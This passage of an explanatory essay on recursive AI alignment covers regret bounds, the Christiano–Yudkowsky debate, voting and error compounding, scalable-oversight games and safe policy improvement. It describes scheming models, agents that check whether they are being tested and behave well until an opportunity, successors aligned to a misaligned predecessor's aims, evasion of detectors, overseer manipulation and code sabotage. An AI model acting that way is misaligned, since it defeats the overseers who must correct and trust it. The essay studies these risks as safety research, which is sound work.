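where T is the number of tasks, N is the number of models in the class and K reflects how many options A must try before it gets a useful signal. A hundred times as many tasks raises the bound only tenfold. If a bound allows 10,000 mistakes in the first million tasks, or 1 percent, then it allows 100,000 in the first hundred million, or 0.1 percent.

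Christiano argues that a well-designed amplification step divides the checking task into subtasks easy enough for some model in the comparison class to do well. By the regret bound, A eventually does them nearly as well on average. He concludes that the amplified system usually succeeds at checking, even though the agent it checks keeps changing.

The critic objected that the bound doesn't limit when mistakes occur. Suppose A has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than the bound allows. It could answer the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound, so repeating a check a few times guarantees nothing. Christiano agreed, and said that developers would have to run the check 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training. He said they could also freeze an agent that seemed safe and keep testing it for much longer. This answered another worry, that if "most" agents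 during training are benign, some aren't.

But the agent might also make its remaining mistakes after training. If the world changes after deployment, the agent may fail and need new feedback from people, who by then may be far too slow. Christiano accepted this too, adding that any machine-learning system has this problem, although an unaligned one could get corrections directly from the world. He thought it more likely than not that people's role could shrink to answering very small questions or disappear, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

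Regret bounds don't cover irreversible failures, because the theory assumes that the learner survives its mistakes and learns from them. The bounds are therefore useful for making the overseer competent, but the control guarantee still has to come from the search for bad inputs.

### Yudkowsky's objections to the training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, objected to both parts of the induction, though he said he might be misunderstanding Christiano.

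The first objection, from Yudkowsky, is that training an agent for X will produce something that mostly matches X but has what he calls "weird squiggles", places where the learned function departs from its target on inputs that look ordinary. Image classifiers already have them, and can mislabel a picture after changes that a person can't see. He thinks that more computing power won't remove all of these departures, and that a powerful agent will run into them because strong optimization leads to unusual plans and situations. When such an agent helps to train the next one, its irregularities affect what the next one learns.

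He also doubts that a suitable first agent exists. Training that works by small automatic adjustments has no aims of its own, but it isn't capable enough to produce precise corrigibility. An agent that could produce it would have to be very capable. He says a person of average intelligence couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. So the first agent able to produce precise corrigibility would already be dangerous, and nothing earlier in the sequence could have aligned it.

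The second objection is that deference is unnatural for a mind. Yudkowsky compares it to an AI believing that 51 is prime, when it is 3 × 17. One could presumably design a brilliant mind that is sane apart from this one error, but training on examples is very unlikely to produce it, because almost everything else the mind learns about arithmetic contradicts the error. He thinks nearly every way of reasoning well similarly leads away from deference. An agent of ordinary intelligence might sincerely defer to its users, then stop as it grew more intelligent and worked out what its other beliefs implied.

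One commenter found a weakness in the comparison. An agent will drop a value that rests on a factual mistake once it discovers the mistake, but wanting to leave other people in charge of their own affairs doesn't depend on any such mistake, and some intelligent people want this. Anyone making the objection would then need to argue separately that deference conflicts with what an intelligent agent wants, rather than with what it knows.

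Christiano's main reply was that Yudkowsky had set the target too high. He hopes to find a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people couldn't recover from even if it happened in the laboratory, rather than one that matches human wishes exactly. For example, an AI that runs a company's computers wouldn't have to learn precisely which files its owners would be glad to lose. It could refuse to touch the backups or the monitoring system at all. Such a wide margin leaves room for many errors about the exact boundary. Christiano hopes both that keeping the margin doesn't make the model much harder to learn and that training can distinguish models that keep it from models that would cross it in some rare case.

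He also denied relying on corrigibility learned in one situation carrying over to another. In his scheme, developers keep training the agent on the unusual inputs that the system itself generates as those inputs change.

A commenter questioned whether catastrophes can be treated separately like this when the AI is working on a large-scale task. If people use it to help prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is the task. Splitting the work into thousands of small decisions and taking votes would protect against scattered errors, but an AI with a mistaken picture of the world would make many of its errors in the same direction. The wide margin is much more convincing for an assistant that can decline a risky action than for one whose inaction is also dangerous.

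An agent might also stay well inside the margin until it sees an opportunity. Another participant imagined one that spends 99 percent of its thinking on being helpful and 1 percent on working out whether anyone is testing it. Such an agent would look as if it were in the middle of the basin. Christiano agreed that this was the case to worry about. He hoped to make the tester's job easier than the agent's. A tester could set the model's internal signals directly, without finding a realistic input that produced them, or could look for any sign of suspicious thinking rather than a complete harmful act.

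The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has developed a different approach to the worst case. It would build an estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, designed to stay accurate even under deliberate attempts to fool it, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. If such an estimator is possible, this could catch failures too rare for any search to find.

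Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working, without a great deal of new effort, as AI scales up. He took Yudkowsky to be arguing for less than one in ten. They agreed that any safe way of amplifying an agent could probably also be used to build a safe AI directly, given enormous resources, and this limits what rounds of amplification can achieve. Yudkowsky concluded that a scheme with rounds is no easier than the original problem. Christiano saw the rounds as a way to reduce the resources needed to a practical level.

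### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Even if training were perfect, safety could still be lost in the amplification step, which combines many agents into one system. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky compares that system to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. The person needn't understand the conversation, so their own preferences don't affect what the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, good people who each carry out one small step of a vast computation can't make the computation good, because none of them understands what it is doing.

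In Christiano's picture, people work for one day each and pass messages along without anyone seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". His test case resembles Christiano's relativity textbook. Workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and reach algebra by evening must together invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they succeed, Yudkowsky expects that they will have been running a program they don't understand, and that their good intentions won't influence how it uses the result.

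Smaller failures don't require such a feat, as the example of helpers deleting names from the hospital's waiting list shows. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a similar case, in which an attempt to raise YouTube's revenue ends with agents counting every view three times. Armstrong observes that an agent given part of a task often can't judge what is harmless. For example, a car taking someone to a meeting may need to know whether a pigeon in the road is a common one or the last male of its species. Giving every helper the full background would solve this, but dividing the task was meant to avoid that.

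In his comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano says that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures in a system. He doesn't claim that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. On this view, the Chinese room is unsafe only if its rules carry out a search for something harmful. The disagreement is then about whether difficult work can be divided up without such a search, and Christiano proposed settling it with experiments on concrete tasks.

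Armstrong describes one way such a search might begin without anyone intending it. A human asks many copies of A[n] for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation trains A[n+1] to produce quickly whatever she accepts. After a few more rounds, the agents may have become very good at getting her approval, which isn't the same as making good plans. Screening them for signs of manipulation favors agents that show none, whether or not they are honest. She may not be able to recover, because the helpers that summarize the evidence for her have the same problem. Armstrong calls this process a random walk in the space of minds, in which each step meets some imperfect local standard but nothing determines where the walk ends up.

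The scheme appealed to Yudkowsky because exact imitation would avoid much of this. He calls the underlying difficulty "X-and-only-X". Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test whether it was designed only for that, and doesn't also make the computer's memory emit signals that a mobile phone could pick up. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would write programs with only the properties that the person would give them. But he thinks that copying people this well is harder than surpassing them, just as it is harder to play Go exactly like a particular master than to beat him. A machine that could copy people this well would already be a superintelligence, and people would need some other way to trust it.

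Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible, but said his approach doesn't depend on it. The copies can make mistakes constantly as long as they contain no harmful optimization. To ensure this, he relies on a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's reasoning and on techniques for the worst case. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone showed him that either was impossible. Both of them think the induction fails without a reliable way to detect hidden aims, which narrows their dispute.

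### The same argument with real models

In a forum debate in autumn 2025, one participant argued that current large language models are fairly intelligent and very well aligned, and named Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the base case for the induction. An aligned model N can help align model N+1. For most of its training, N+1 is less capable than N, so developers can establish its values early, while N can still check them. People can also learn from failures along the way, because one new model is unlikely to gain overwhelming power.

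An Anthropic researcher replied that this was the main plan and had a reasonable chance of working, but gave several reasons for concern. A misaligned model that does the research for its successor can align that successor with its own aims and leave the more capable system to seize power. Training a model against a misalignment detector may just teach it to evade the detector instead of fixing the misalignment. And Anthropic still relied heavily on people to find alignment problems, so nobody had yet tested a sequence in which models did most of the checking.

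The researcher also argued that capability grows exponentially, which makes each gap between models larger than the last. Someone else asked what units this claim used. Suppose successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. The differences grow from one hour to two to four, but each model's task length is always twice the previous model's. On ratings based on how often one model beats another, progress had looked roughly linear. If a two-hour task splits into two one-hour tasks, the older model can attempt it in pieces, and the relevant measure is the ratio, which is constant. Whether the steps are getting harder therefore depends on whether the work of overseeing a more intelligent system can be divided in this way, which the researcher doubted.

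### A basin of good deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines what would have to be true before people could defer to AIs. Deferring here means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, handling other risks and making strategic decisions. The AIs should remain corrigible to some group of people, but those people would no longer check each step.

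An AI is in the *basin of good deference* if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it creates are even more aligned, wise and competent, without causing a catastrophe or building something that does. This extends Christiano's basin beyond corrigibility, because a perfectly obedient AI with poor judgment might increase capabilities too fast and lose control of its successor. Like S*, Redwood's basin is defined by what an agent's successors will be like, but it also requires them to improve, so the first AI only has to be good enough to start the process.

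Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, though it calls the situation unclear. It thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin is very hard to get into. Staying in may also take a lot of research. Redwood defines a "deference-goodness tax" as the research effort needed to stay in the basin, as a fraction of the effort needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new level takes 100 days of research and the tax is 50 percent, keeping the AIs trustworthy takes the equivalent of another 50 days. The tax could be close to zero, or it could be 1,000 percent, in which case a rival that skipped this work would soon be far ahead. The tax plays much the same role as the cost condition in the definition of safe scalability, except that the AIs may be able to gain more time for this work, for example by helping to negotiate a slowdown.

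Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage successfully at ">90%?", given a good start and a small or moderate lead over other risks, such as a month. This is much more optimistic than anything in the 2018 exchange, but it depends on a condition that the earlier critics thought nobody could meet. For most of its analysis, Redwood assumes that the first AIs aren't *scheming* (pretending to be aligned while working against their developers) and that behavioral tests aren't badly misleading for some other reason. It acknowledges that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty.

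Redwood advises handing over to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability required, roughly that of top human experts. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Armstrong's objection applies in a milder form, since a weaker AI's good behavior is weaker evidence about its successors. Redwood would therefore have to judge both how the first AIs behave and how well they can improve their successors. Improving successors is an open-ended task on which people can't effectively check an AI's work, so developers would have to test the AIs on easier tasks and hope the results carry over.

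## How do small failures add up over many rounds?

In the induction, a safe agent always has a safe successor. A real procedure could at best make this very likely. Suppose each round has a 0.1 percent chance of turning a safe agent into an unsafe one, independently of the other rounds. The chance that no failure occurs in n rounds is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 100 rounds and 37 percent for 1,000.

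This arithmetic is too pessimistic if the failures have a common cause. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that the training method has a flaw that ruins every round, and otherwise no round fails, then 1,000 rounds are no riskier than one. The risk per round also falls, to about 0.01 percent, if developers detect nine out of ten unsafe successors and train replacements before going on. The chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely then rises to 90 percent.

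Even if failures in different rounds are not independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances for each round. If the first round had a 0.1 percent chance of failure and each later round had half the chance of the one before, the total could never exceed 0.2 percent. But later agents are more capable and probably harder to check, so the risk may well grow from round to round.

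### How amplification multiplies errors

Christiano warned that amplification can make failures grow much faster than this, because one amplified decision uses many calls to the agent. Let e be the chance that a single call goes wrong badly enough to spoil the whole result, for instance by manipulating the person in charge. If a decision takes m calls, the chance that at least one of them is bad is at most m × e. A successor that imitates the amplified system will go wrong about that often, and the next round multiplies the rate by m again. After n rounds the bound is

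mⁿ × e.

With m = 1,000 and e = one in a billion, the bound on the chance of failure is one in a million after one round and one in a thousand after two. After three rounds it reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the bad calls are independent, the actual chance of failure is about 63 percent after three rounds and almost 100 percent after four.

Most mistakes spread less easily than this, since a person can often notice a wrong answer or work around it. The calculation also assumes that the successor learns by imitation. Suppose it instead learns from rewards between 0 and 1, and the overseer gives a terrible action a reward of 1 in 1 percent of cases. The action's average reward rises by only 0.01, so a well-trained agent still avoids it. Christiano thought further protection might be necessary even then, because real training never optimizes the reward perfectly.

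### Voting

Christiano's countermeasure is *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies of an agent that usually behaves well into a group that fails less often. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies might act on such an urge on only one day in a billion, because two copies would rarely feel it at the same time.

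The simplest method is to take the majority of three answers. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

Taking the majority of three independent answers reduces an error rate of 20 percent to 10.4 percent. Taking the majority of three such majorities, which requires nine answers, reduces it to about 3 percent. This only works if each answer is wrong less than half the time. If each answer is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

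Voting can reduce errors by more than amplification increases them if the agent is reliable enough to begin with. If developers replace each of the m calls with a vote of three, voting lowers a small error rate e to about 3e², and amplification then raises it to about 3me². The result is lower than e only if e is below 1/(3m), which is one in 3,000 for m = 1,000. An agent that fails once in a billion calls becomes far more reliable with every round, while one that fails once in a thousand fails about three times as often after one round.

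Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how well voting can work on a simple task. They had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately, calling the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a single attempt at each move would produce about a thousand mistakes. With a three-vote lead, their formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of making none, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

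The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because each move has one correct answer, and the prompt already contained a strategy for finding it. A request for advice may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. Three agents will usually give three different answers. If the agents with good answers can't recognize that the others' answers are also good, the group will still choose the bad one 1 percent of the time.

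Christiano therefore suggests that the three agents talk for a while, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of. This lowers the error rate only if well-meaning agents can identify good proposals better than chance. The agents must also be about equally able, because a malicious agent much more intelligent than the other two could mislead them. Long tasks are harder because, if the group adopts one agent's first move, the later moves may depend on a plan that only this agent understands, and the others can't take over if that agent goes wrong. The group would need a shared plan that any member could continue.

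All this discussion leaves less time for the task itself, so reliability amplification makes the agent less capable. Suppose each round of capability amplification adds 10 levels of ability and makes failures 1,000 times as likely, while each round of reliability amplification removes 2 levels and makes failures 100 times rarer. Three rounds of reliability amplification then cancel the added risk from two rounds of capability amplification, and the agent gains 20 levels and loses 6. If capability amplification added only 2 levels per round, the agent would gain 4 levels, lose 6 and end up less capable than it started. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that the agent would gain more ability than it lost in practice.

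Voting also has limited reliability when the step that counts the votes makes mistakes. John von Neumann studied this problem for computers built from faulty parts. As William Evans and Leonard Schulman (2003) explain, majority votes cannot reduce errors at all if the voting component fails at least one time in six. Below that rate, they help only up to a point. If the component reverses the result 1 percent of the time, repeated voting brings the error rate down to slightly more than 1 percent and no further. In an agent-improvement procedure, errors by the human and the training method limit reliability in a similar way.

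### Why shared errors defeat voting

Copies of one agent have the same training and often make the same mistakes. Suppose every copy fails on the same 10 percent of questions, and each independently fails on one in nine of the rest. Each copy is then wrong 20 percent of the time. A majority vote of three copies is wrong 13.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent if all their failures were independent, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 10 percent.

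*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the share of correct votes has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

If voters err independently, the variance of the fraction who err shrinks toward zero as the number of voters N grows. If each voter errs with probability p and any two voters' errors have correlation ρ > 0, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand voters reduce the variance about as much as five independent voters would.

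Using different models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, so the most common answer was often wrong.

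*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among more accurate models, and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. If this trend continues as a procedure builds more capable agents, voting will give less protection in later rounds, when a failure would do the most damage.

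A different voting rule can help somewhat. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 language models, shows that shared errors can change how many votes a committee should require, particularly when wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it. Developers might deploy a successor only if nearly every reviewer approves it. They would then reject more safe agents, and still accept an unsafe one if no reviewer could see its flaw.

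The same problem affects evidence about safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of agents in which each helps to establish that the next isn't scheming. In their example, one agent writes ten research papers that support its successor's safety, all based on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 1 in 10 billion. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false, and every paper would be wrong if it were, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues add that the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly. For example, a new agent might become able to interfere with its own training, which would invalidate every result that assumed it couldn't.

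### Making bad inputs harder to find

Voting makes failure more likely on an input that causes most copies to misbehave. If an agent goes wrong on some question 80 percent of the time, a majority of three goes wrong almost 90 percent of the time. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this problem and wondered why an agent would ever fail at random, regardless of its input. Christiano treats the two kinds of failure as separate problems. Reliability amplification is for occasional failures, while *security amplification* is meant to make the inputs that trigger bad behavior harder to find.

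He measures security by the difficulty of finding such an input, not by the fraction of inputs that are bad. One harmful message among a trillion is a serious danger if an attacker can work out what it is, but not if finding it would take longer than any attacker has. If each round made the search take ten times as long, an attack that once took an hour would take a million hours, or about 114 years, after six rounds.

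Christiano's proposed method, *meta-execution*, has many copies of an agent process an input, with no copy seeing all of it. In his example, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire." The agent doesn't know about this weakness, so it can't deliberately avoid the phrase. Under meta-execution, one copy might see only the word "solitaire" and answer questions about it, while another works with the abstract claim that somebody is not doing a certain activity. The copies can also randomly vary how they pass on information. An attacker would then have to get the system to reassemble the phrase, which should be harder than sending it directly.

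This is less convincing for a persuasive but false argument, because somebody has to judge whether its conclusion follows. The copies could examine a description of how they evaluated the argument, then a description of that examination, and so on. But an argument might remain convincing at every level and still be wrong, which would make it an obstruction because further rounds would never make it harder to exploit. Christiano couldn't construct a plausible example and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack.

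He later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses an agent inherits from people. Training can introduce new ones in every round, and developers would have to deal with those separately.

### Overseeing a stronger model in stages

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on how likely a chain of overseers is to hold. They model oversight as a game between a *Guard*, usually the weaker player, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get around it. Each language model gets one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

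1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 percent chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9 percent.

They then compare these ratings with a model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They expect a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't change its rating in the game. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

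The nested scheme divides the distance between a trusted model and a much stronger one into n equal steps. The trusted model acts as Guard against a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next step. Every Guard must win, so the chance of success is the product of the Guards' chances of winning at each step.

In the simplest case, a point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Let D be the total distance in general ability, and let a be the Guard's advantage, meaning how far its rating would exceed the Houdini's if both had the same general ability. The Houdini's rating is then D/n − a points higher than the Guard's at every step, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

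(1 + 10^((D/n − a) / 400))⁻ⁿ.

The table gives the result for a distance of 1,200 points, calculated from this formula.

| Number of steps | Guard's advantage is 800 points | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 83.1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 75.5% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 34.4% | almost 0 |

With an 800-point advantage, the first few divisions into smaller steps help a lot, because each Guard faces a much weaker opponent. But even against a Houdini of equal general ability, the Guard loses about 1 percent of the time. Once the steps are small, each additional one adds roughly that much risk and makes the others only slightly safer. Without an advantage, the Guard has at best an even chance of winning each game, and each additional step adds another game it could lose.

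When Guards have a large advantage, the best number of steps has a simple formula. The chance of losing any one game is small, so the total risk is roughly n times that chance, which is proportional to

n × 10^(D / (400n)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = D × ln(10) / 400, or about D/174. For 1,200 points this is 6.9, which agrees with the best result in the table. The best step size is therefore about 174 points, regardless of D. Engels and colleagues also prove that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage, or when the Houdini's advantage is very large.

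They applied the scheme to four games, which involve identifying a hidden enemy (Mafia), judging between opposing arguments (Debate), finding sabotage in a program (Backdoor Code) and preventing a simulated AI from escaping (Wargames). For a 400-point gap in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
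| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The chances of successful oversight are worse for larger gaps. A shorter account by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts these chances near zero beyond about 1,000 points, though in the paper Debate levels off at about 50 percent.

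In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, so the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code it helped Houdinis more, and two steps were best only within a limited range, beyond which one step was best. More capable Houdinis did better there because they were more likely to write sabotage that worked, not because they were better at hiding it from the Guard.

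These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. Engels and colleagues played only single games and calculated the results for chains by assuming independent steps. They also told every Houdini to work against its Guard. A real successor may not try to escape, and then the chain would fail less often. But the estimates may also be too optimistic, because the scheme treats a model as trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. Finding sabotage in one program doesn't show that the model that wrote it can be trusted to inspect the next model.

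In IDA, a person helped by many copies of the current agent would also judge the next one. Most of these Guards lacked such help, though in Backdoor Code the Guard's verdict was already a majority of five judgments by the same model. If the help in IDA added 800 points, the first column of the earlier table would apply instead of the second, but nobody has measured its effect in these games.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

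Smaller steps require more rounds, so whether they make the whole sequence safer depends on how quickly the risk of each step falls with its size. If a step one tenth the size is one hundredth as risky, ten small steps together carry a tenth of the risk of one large step. If it is still half as risky, they carry about five times the risk. Dividing the steps further eventually increases the total risk if some of the risk is the same for a step of any size, such as an error that training introduces every time.

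Chains of small steps can improve performance. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained language models on chess puzzles using answers from weaker models. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 38.1 percent of the test puzzles when trained directly on answers from the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion. Adding a chain of intermediate-sized models between the two raised this only to 39.1 percent. The researchers then added a filter that used a teacher model's internal signals to predict which of its answers were correct, and kept only the most trustworthy ones. With the filter, direct training reached 44.1 percent and the chain 48.2 percent, so the chain's advantage grew from one point to about four. But the filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, and nobody has a comparable set of examples for whether an advanced agent is safe.

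An image classifier can be adapted to gradually changing conditions by having it label slightly unfamiliar pictures, learn from its own labels, and move on to less familiar ones. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the updated model replaced the one producing the labels. More frequent updates helped up to a point, after which the accuracy of the standard method fell rapidly. A later theoretical paper, *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), also concludes that there is a best number of intermediate stages, which depends partly on how different the last conditions are from the first.

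The 2021 paper offers two explanations for the fall. Errors may have accumulated from one teacher to the next, or each stage may have had too little training. The second problem would also apply to safety testing. With 100 days in total, developers could spend 10 days testing each of 10 successors, but only 1 day testing each of 100. More rounds would then make each check worse, even though the agents being compared were closer in ability.

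Small steps also do little about a blind spot that the overseer and its successor share. If neither can recognize a certain kind of manipulation, narrowing the gap between them doesn't help either one detect it, and the flaw can persist through many careful rounds.

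## Can training be guaranteed not to make an agent worse?

Voting and smaller steps limit the damage from a bad round of training. Reinforcement learning theory offers more direct protection through training methods that provably keep a new policy from being much worse than the old one. These methods compare policies by *expected return*, the total reward a policy earns on average. Unlike Christiano's order, expected return lets a gain in one situation make up for a loss in another.

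Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A training method achieves *safe policy improvement* if

Pr[ J(new) ≥ J(old) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the loss that developers will tolerate and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Returning the old policy unchanged meets this condition, as it did the per-round one. Both ζ and δ add up over many rounds.

### Three methods of safe policy improvement

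A candidate policy can look better than the old one and still do worse, because developers judge its choices in situations that the old policy reaches, and the candidate soon reaches others. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) address this with *conservative policy iteration*, which changes the policy only slightly by following the candidate with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise.

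The *advantage* of an action is how much more return it brings than the old policy's usual behavior, if the old policy takes over again afterwards. Let A be the candidate's average advantage in the situations that the old policy reaches, and R the largest possible reward. The discount factor γ makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. On a scale where returns run from 0 to R, choosing

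α = (1 − γ)A / (4R)

raises the return by at least A² / (8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.2, the new policy follows the candidate on one step in 200, and the guaranteed gain is 0.005. Once A has fallen to 0.02, the guaranteed gain is a hundred times smaller.

This requires a good estimate of A, so developers must be able to try actions in the real environment and restart it from a suitable range of situations. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that such guarantees apply only to *tabular* or nearly tabular policies, which store a separate entry for each situation. Mainstream algorithms use neural networks instead, and the paper proposes new algorithms meant to extend the guarantees to neural network policies.

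Often developers can't experiment and have only records of what the old policy did. High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, uses these records to test a candidate. It weights each recorded sequence of actions by how much likelier the candidate would have been to produce it, then averages the weighted returns. Developers accept the candidate only if a statistical lower bound on its return is higher than the old policy's return. If there are n independent records and the weighted returns lie between 0 and b, one simple lower bound is

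estimate − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With b = 4, n = 10,000 and δ = 5 percent, this subtracts about 0.05. A candidate with an estimated return of 0.60 could therefore replace an old policy with a return of 0.50.

The test needs no model of the environment, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between two actions, and the candidate always takes the first. In a task of 20 steps, only about one record in a million matches the candidate at every step. Every other record has a weight of zero, so it provides almost no information about how the candidate would perform.

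Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decide action by action instead. They count how often the records contain each action in each situation. If an action appears fewer than N times, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did. The new policy can shift the remaining probability to whichever well-tested action looks best. For X situations, K actions and returns between −V and V, the guarantee holds with

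ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2XK · 2ˣ / δ) ) − G,

where the exponent of the second 2 is the number of situations and G is the new policy's apparent gain in a model fitted to the records. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and a known old policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, extend it to cases where developers must estimate the old policy from the data, for example when people made the recorded decisions.

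The formula requires a lot of data. One test environment is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and γ = 0.95. If V = 1, δ = 5 percent and G = 0, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an N of about 33 million. In practice, developers choose a much smaller N and rely on experiments. Laroche and colleagues found that their method beat existing algorithms both on average and in the worst runs. A looser variant, which can also drop actions that look bad on little evidence, has no proven guarantee but was even safer in their tests.

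### Learning from a better teacher

In iterated distillation and amplification, the new agent learns from a more capable system, but a small step toward a better teacher does not always help. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, study *self-distillation*, in which a language model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information, such as a worked solution or the error messages from a failed program. This resembles a round of amplification and distillation, with the extra information in place of more time and helpers.

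Training reduces some measure of the difference between the two. If the student takes action a with probability p(a) and the teacher with probability q(a), two common measures are

reverse KL = Σ p(a) · log[ p(a) / q(a) ], and

forward cross-entropy = −Σ q(a) · log p(a).

A third, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares both policies with the midpoint between them.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small, idealized step of size η that reduces the reverse KL changes the student's expected return by about

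−η · Cov( r(a), log[ p(a) / q(a) ] ),

where r(a) is the reward for action a. The covariance is positive if the actions that the student overuses, compared with the teacher, tend to be good ones. In that case the step lowers the return, even if the teacher earns more overall.

The paper's example has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The first two rows of the table give the paper's student and teacher. The other rows show the student after one step of size 0.1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

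| Policy | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 0.275 |
| Teacher | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 0.325 |
| After reverse KL | 6.3% | 38.6% | 55.2% | 0.256 |
| After Jensen-Shannon | 5.3% | 44.0% | 50.7% | 0.273 |
| After forward cross-entropy | 7.5% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 0.280 |

The student takes the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher does. Reverse KL penalizes this difference most, so training shifts probability away from the mediocre action, mostly to the bad action, which the student already takes half the time. Jensen-Shannon has the same problem to a lesser degree.

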